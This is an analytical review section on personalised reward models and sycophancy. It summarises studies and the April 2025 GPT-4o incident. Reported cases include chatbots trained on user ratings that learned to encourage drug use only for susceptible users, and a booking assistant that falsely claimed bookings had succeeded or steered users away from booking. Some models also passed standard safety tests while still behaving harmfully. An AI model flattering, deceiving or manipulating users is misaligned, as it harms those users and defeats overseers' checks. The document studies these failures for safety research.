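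Another response is to look for a better accuracy test. Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench, which lists the points an answer should cover for each asker, and compared six reward models' accuracy on it with the quality of the text produced using them. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for a tuned policy, compared with 0.09 and 0.14 for a test based on PRISM. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the language model that judged the text used the same lists as the benchmark. The results are therefore weak support for Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor of text quality.

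### Blind tests with the original users

The most direct test is to ask people whether they like the text written for them. Kirk and colleagues did this with 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The first was an unadapted Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the second was the same model tuned with DPO on everyone's PRISM choices. The third used the DPO form of P-RLHF, with a vector for each participant. The fourth was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters whose prompt included the participant's demographic details, either alone or with a summary of their preferences written by GPT-4o.

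| | Favourite after the first reply | Rating compared with the unadapted model (0–100 scale) | Hypothetical weekly price compared with the unadapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unadapted model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled tuning accounts for about three quarters of P-RLHF's gain in ratings, so contradictory preferences in the pool did not stop pooled tuning from helping people on average. The remaining 1.5 points are statistically significant, but the difference in first choices narrowly missed significance, and the difference in final rankings was well short of it. These averages don't show whether participants with rare tastes gained more from their own vectors.

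Length explains part of the result. The tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unadapted model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the pooled model's lead over the unadapted model shrank more than P-RLHF's, which remained significant, so personal tuning seems to have done more than lengthen the replies.

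The prompted model came last here, whereas prompting did best in the experiment with titles. But Rezk and colleagues' prompts contained examples of the desired text, while Kirk and colleagues' prompts described a person. Descriptions may be a poor substitute for examples. Chen and colleagues found that participants' specific requests for shorter or longer answers predicted how much they valued length, but their general priorities did not. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with stronger language models and more carefully written prompts.

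Using a stronger model doesn't guarantee that personalisation will improve the text. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, annotators judging on other people's behalf rated 54.6% of personalised answers as worse than or equal to generic ones. Even answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were rated only slightly above neutral on average.

Simulated users would make blind tests much cheaper. Kirk and colleagues also had their GPT-4o simulations rank the four conversations each participant had held. GPT-4o named the participant's favourite in 40% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Over all participants, GPT-4o correctly ranked both tuned models ahead of the other two. But it ranked pooled tuning above P-RLHF, which reversed the small difference the experiment was meant to measure.

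## Experiments and incidents of flattery in models that adapt to users

A reward model learns to predict what people will approve of, and many people approve of responses that agree with them. A language model tuned on its scores can become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Fitting the reward model to one person can reduce or increase sycophancy towards that person, depending on what they tend to reward.

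### Where a taste for agreement comes from

Suppose Ana wrongly tells a chatbot that heat pumps never need servicing. One reply agrees with her and another corrects her. If Ana picks the agreeing reply 80% of the time in such cases, a reward model fitted to her choices will score agreement 1.4 points higher than correction. Her choices don't show whether she likes agreement in general or believes what she said.

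*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) distinguishes two reasons raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Some find agreement kinder, even when they don't share the belief, while others share it and pick the answer that matches. The second motive should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, so the paper conjectures that such "author-coupled" training produces more sycophantic models than training on independent raters. The paper doesn't test this conjecture, which would apply to personalised reward models trained on a user's own chats, since these are author-coupled by design.

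Pooling dilutes Ana's mistake if other people rate the replies to her prompts, since most of them won't share it. It helps much less if everybody rates only their own chats, as in PRISM. Ana then rewards agreement with her claims and Ben rewards agreement with his, so both sets of choices support a general rule of agreeing with the user. Their choices don't cancel out even if they hold opposite views, because each prompt indicates which view to endorse.

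Pooling users' preferences dilutes a taste for agreement that only a few of them have, while personalisation can make sycophancy nearly certain for those few. Suppose 10% of users pick the agreeing reply 80% of the time and everyone else picks it 30% of the time, so that it gets 35% of all picks. Suppose also that the original language model agrees half the time and the strength of the KL penalty is $\beta = 0.25$. A policy tuned on the pooled scores will agree in about 8% of its replies, whoever the user is. With separate scores for each group, the policy will agree in 3% of its replies to the larger group and in more than 99% of its replies to the smaller one.

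### When tuning strengthens the bias

Shapira and colleagues derive how much tuning changes the share of agreeing answers to a prompt that contains a false claim. Let $p$ be this share before tuning and $p'$ the share afterwards. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones, where $r$ is the reward model's score. Then

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

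Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The size of the change also depends on how often the original model agreed. If every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one and $\beta = 1$, tuning raises an agreement rate of 20% to about 40%, but a rate of 1% to less than 3%.

With gentle tuning, whether a model agrees with users more or less often depends on the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. With strong tuning, a few very high scores can decide it. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time before tuning. Correcting answers all score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −1, and the remaining one scores 4, so correcting answers have the higher average. Gentle tuning ($\beta = 10$) lowers the share of agreeing answers to 19%, but strong tuning ($\beta = 1$) raises it to 59%. Personal scorers may be more prone to such scoring errors because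 they learn from so little data. Cai and colleagues warn that narrow feedback from one user can make reward hacking worse.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling became more sycophantic as the number of candidates grew, and on the others it became less so, as the theory predicts. The experiment supports the mechanism, but all the reward models were shared, so it doesn't compare them with personalised ones.

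### Agreement in preference data

Agreement is often the right response, which makes sycophancy hard to measure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, meaning answers that endorse or fail to challenge a claim that needed correction. An automated grader labels the claim and rates the answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 answers.

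The researchers used the grader in three separate studies, one each on preference data, automated judges and user profiles. They never trained a model on the preference data, so the studies don't trace a single bias from people's choices to a finished chatbot.

The preference data came from Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. The lead in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

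| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Lead, all claims | 10.6 points | 8.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Lead, valid factual claims | 14.5 points | 14.2 points | 4.1 points |
| Lead, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | 3.4 points | 23.4 points | −2.3 points |

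People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, and in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment the preference was stronger when the user was right. But if most users in the training data make valid claims, a reward model may still learn to favour agreement without learning to check the claim.

Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its visitors, who write their own prompts, clearly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. This fits the author-coupling conjecture, but the HH-RLHF crowdworkers also judged from the user's position and showed much less of this preference. The datasets differ in too many other ways to settle whether the conjecture is right. Some of these categories may also hold little more than 100 comparisons, in which case the leads could easily be off by several points.

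These are averages over many people, and a personal scorer would be most sycophantic for people who reward agreement much more than average. The study doesn't estimate how many such people there are. There may be few in Community Alignment, since Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting individual weights there did not improve predictions.

### Judges with written instructions

During tuning, a language model with written instructions can act as a judge, scoring answers in place of a trained reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether harmless-sounding instructions can reward agreement. They searched 3,602 values and chose 20, including supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote two sets of grading criteria for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. Their request to Claude didn't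 mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each set of criteria. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. It appeared for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

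The effect is small, considering that the researchers chose these values to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the gap went in both directions. A user who asks for a supportive chatbot may get a slightly more sycophantic one, but most stated values probably don't carry this risk.

### Profiles and stored conversations

Much of the evidence on personalisation and sycophancy concerns text placed before the user's message rather than reward models. In their third study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 existing language models 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular invented user. The table shows how much inappropriate agreement changed when other text preceded the message.

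| Text before the message | Change |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.4 points |
| Long conversation containing a user's personal details, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Profile of a different user | little change |
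| Long conversation about maths, science and coding only | −1.5 points |

The last two rows are controls, which rule out the explanation that any profile, or any long text, makes models more agreeable. The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The increase was the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims.

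Some of the increase may be reasonable, because the researchers labelled each claim before the test and a profile could contain facts that make the user's claim more believable. The users were synthetic and the messages were written to elicit flattery, so 7 points is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues collected real conversations from 38 American students, who each sent a chatbot about 90 everyday questions over two weeks. They then asked five language models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile summarising it. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything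 wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Neither kind of user context significantly changed GPT 5.1's sycophancy rate, so knowing about the user does not inevitably make a model more sycophantic. But even without context, GPT 5.1 failed to suggest any fault in 41% of cases.

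The large increases in sycophancy with memory profiles could come from the information in the profile, the accompanying instruction to personalise the reply, or both. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more. Conversations about nobody in particular also made three of the models more sycophantic, by 5 to 15 points, whereas unrelated conversations in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study made models less sycophantic.

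The exact figures are less reliable than they look. They are estimates from a regression with separate terms for men and for liberals, so as the formula is written, each change describes the eight participants who were neither, although Jain and colleagues found no significant differences between these groups. Llama 4 Scout also produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to leave out.

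The participants themselves rated a second kind of sycophancy, how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Context alone made no significant difference in the two models tested. The match became closer only when a model had correctly inferred the participant's politics.

Both studies show that knowledge of a user can make existing chatbots more agreeable, but neither tested a personalised reward model. Training on that user's approval is a separate route to sycophancy. A product could combine the two, but no experiment described here measures their combined effect.

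### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Training on users' approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeatedly had the model talk to these users, then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

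In one setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs, and some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. When all users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds of training. When only 2% did, the model still learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% sensible advice. It told the two groups apart by descriptions of the users' character, even when these descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

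In another setting, a booking assistant whose booking tool had failed learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also became more harmful after this kind of training.

The susceptible users were all simulated and reliably rewarded harmful advice, whereas real people are less consistent. Williams and colleagues argue that the result would hold even if only a small minority of real users behaved this way. As evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues (not the team behind *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*) in which RLHF led language models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions.

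The experiment used a single policy, trained directly on the ratings, so the policy had to learn which users were susceptible. This would be much harder with paid annotators, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. It would be easier with a separate scorer for each user, because a susceptible user's scorer would give harmful encouragement a high score from the start and the policy wouldn't have to learn who was susceptible. Williams and colleagues expect models fitted to single users to make the problem worse, but they didn't train any.

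### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a real product involved a shared model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

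The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also reports that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

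Tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before a launch. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the favourable user data. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether they like it.

OpenAI changed several things at once and described its assessment as early, so the incident doesn't show how much of the flattery came from user ratings. If ratings were a major cause, the preference for agreement must have been common enough to remain even when ratings were pooled across a user base of hundreds of millions.

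The incident can't show whether personalised reward models would have done better or worse. Users who disliked the flattery might have trained theirs to penalise it, but users who enjoyed it might have received more of it for longer. Public complaints would also be less likely if only a few people received the worst replies.

### Products that learn one user's preferences

The image generator Midjourney openly fits its output to each user, using a profile built from the user's choices between pairs of images. Before it introduced this feature, its models filled the gaps in a prompt with preferences that generally reflected those of the whole community, as The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* reported.

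A Midjourney profile needs at least 40 ratings and is fairly stable by 200, though 2,000 still improve it, according to the company's *Profiles and Moodboards*. That is far more than PRISM's participants supplied, but rating images is quick. Version 7 asked users to rate about 200 images before using it and was the first version with personalisation on by default, according to Digital Watch's *Midjourney’s V7 debuts with personalization and improved image quality*. Midjourney still offers profiles with version 8.2, according to its *Using the Website*.

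Midjourney gives users unusual control over their profiles. *Personalization*, an older help page, explains that they can switch the profile off, set its strength from 0 to 1,000, and apply another person's profile by typing that person's code. Anyone can therefore check whether a profile has any effect by trying the same prompt with someone else's code. The page doesn't explain whether the profile is a reward model, a learned vector or something else.

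Sycophancy is a smaller danger in image generation than in a chatbot, because a request for a picture of a cat in a poppy field contains no false claim for the model to endorse.

In its two accounts of the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said that ChatGPT users could already write custom instructions, and promised a choice of default personalities and a way to influence conversations through real-time feedback. Neither account mentions a reward model fitted to one person. Jain and colleagues say that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history, which also adds information to the input. ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, and Gemini's use of search history, are therefore closer to the experiments with profiles than to the personalised reward models in the research literature.

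### Safeguards

Cai and colleagues propose a shared safety model that filters or constrains what the personal scores may select. Such a filter works only if it detects the harm. Their own system doesn't enforce such a limit, and they didn't test one.

In the closest available test, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to remove training conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, however well users had rated them. This often reduced harmful behaviour but didn't reliably stop it. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, and the filter didn't remove these conversations.

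The filter in that experiment screened training data, but a shared safety model could also screen each answer before the user sees it. This should work better against open encouragement of drug use or violence, because GPT-4o mini detected most of it. A model trained only on the borderline conversations that passed the filter still produced openly harmful ones. Screening answers would do little about the booking assistant's gentler tactics, which the judge often failed to detect. A current model would probably be a better judge than GPT-4o mini, but it would also have to judge more capable policies.

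An ordinary shared reward model would be a poor choice for the filter. On about a third of prompts, the public ones that Shapira and colleagues tested gave a higher score to the answer that agreed with the user's mistake, so they would sometimes reinforce the personal scorer's error instead of correcting it.

A more targeted remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false claim. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that prevents tuning from increasing agreement on a prompt is

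$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

If answers that agree with the user all score 1 point more than answers that correct the user, the penalty is 1 point. They derived this correction but did not test it. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. It also only prevents sycophancy from increasing and does not remove what the original model already had.

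Personal scorers complicate the choice of penalty. If every user had the same penalty of 1 point, a user whose scorer favours agreement by 3 points would still have a lead of 2 points for agreement. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that agreed with this user 20% of the time before tuning would then agree 65% of the time. The developer would have to set the penalty separately for each user, with the largest penalties for the people who most like being agreed with.

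Williams and colleagues found that mixing general safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the drug-use setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. But the added examples improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding user profiles when a question calls for factual correction. They didn't test this as a safeguard, but their results without a profile roughly indicate how well it could work. The system would have to recognise such questions in advance, and withholding a profile would not correct a reward model that has already learned to favour agreement.

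After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release. Averaging over many test conversations is a reasonable place to start for a shared model, but it can miss nearly all harmful behaviour in personalised models. If a system always manipulates 2% of its users and never the others, the average rate is only 2%. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues where 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests. A useful test would have to run the scorer for each kind of user separately, including users who consistently reward agreement.
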